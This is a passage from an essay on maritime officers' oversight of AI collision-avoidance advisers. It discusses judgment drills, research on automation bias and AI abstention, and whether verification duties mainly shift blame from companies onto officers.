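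Tsipursky proposes a training exercise in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, an opinion article published on 20 November 2026. A simulated assistant gives a reassuring summary, and the instructor then supplies an observation from another source that contradicts it. The trainee has to explain the discrepancy before deciding which to believe. The instructor assesses whether the trainee can state the summary's claims, identify the observations that would confirm or refute them, name what is still unknown, and explain when to call someone with more authority.

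The proposal is hypothetical and includes no trial, but other research supports parts of it. Its most valuable item is probably naming what is unknown. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no financial incentive declined to judge 35% of the time without advice, but only 1% of the time with AI advice. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice to 7%. Officers who feel obliged to give an answer may never acknowledge the doubt that Rule 7 requires them to treat as a risk.

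In the drill, the instructor supplies the conflicting observation, but at sea the officer has to look for it. A harder version would give the trainee a "hold course" recommendation, a false AIS position and a working radar, without pointing out the conflict. The instructor could then see whether the trainee checked the AIS position against the radar. Including some exercises with correct advice could show whether the drill had taught trainees to reject all advice.

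Fewer but better alerts would give officers more time for each one. Schliemann-Haug's comparison of two passenger ships suggests that settings alone can change the number of alarms considerably. An adviser could also withhold recommendations when its data are weak. If it withheld 100 of its 1,000 recommendations, including six of the ten wrong ones, officers would check 900 recommendations containing four errors and judge 100 encounters without advice.

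*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment on how withholding some AI advice affects people's acceptance of the rest. Participants judge each case first and rate their confidence. For one group, the AI withholds advice on two tasks, while for the other it recommends the alternative option on two. The first group sees a message when the AI is giving no advice. A bridge system should also display such a message, because an empty screen could mean "no danger", "not sure" or "not detected". In Bahner's experiment, most participants who had never experienced a missed fault in training overlooked the first fault the aid missed, and they seem to have taken its silence to mean that there was no fault.

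### Whether checking mainly moves the blame

A company might require verification mainly so that it can blame the officer if something goes wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, raises this concern about automated decisions in general in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It argues that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. It also notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right.

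This fear would be reasonable on a bridge. In the first calculation, the officer rejected 15 recommendations and was right about only five. If the company reviewed those cases afterwards and criticised officers for the ten needless rejections, they would soon learn to press "accept", even though the five correct rejections might have mattered far more.

A person has to be responsible for the ship because, as Berger and colleagues point out, a human expert can be held legally and ethically accountable, unlike an algorithm. In an emergency, the crew need to know who decides, and the families of people killed in a collision need someone who can answer for what happened. Removing the officer's duty to check might leave nobody on board who felt obliged to question the advice, and it would not make the manufacturer or the shipowner more careful.

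That is a strong argument for naming a responsible person, but it does not justify every check a company might assign to them. If a procedure requires six minutes of bearings for each of three ships, and the system gives its advice six minutes before a turn is due, the officer cannot complete the checks and still act in time. After a collision, the company could point out that the officer had not followed the procedure, but the fault would lie with the people who wrote it and decided how many officers to put on the bridge.

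A fair procedure would make the officer responsible for a check that someone has shown can be done on that ship, in that traffic and with that crew. The company would be responsible for the settings, the staffing and the choice of check, and its managers too should have to sign for those decisions by name.
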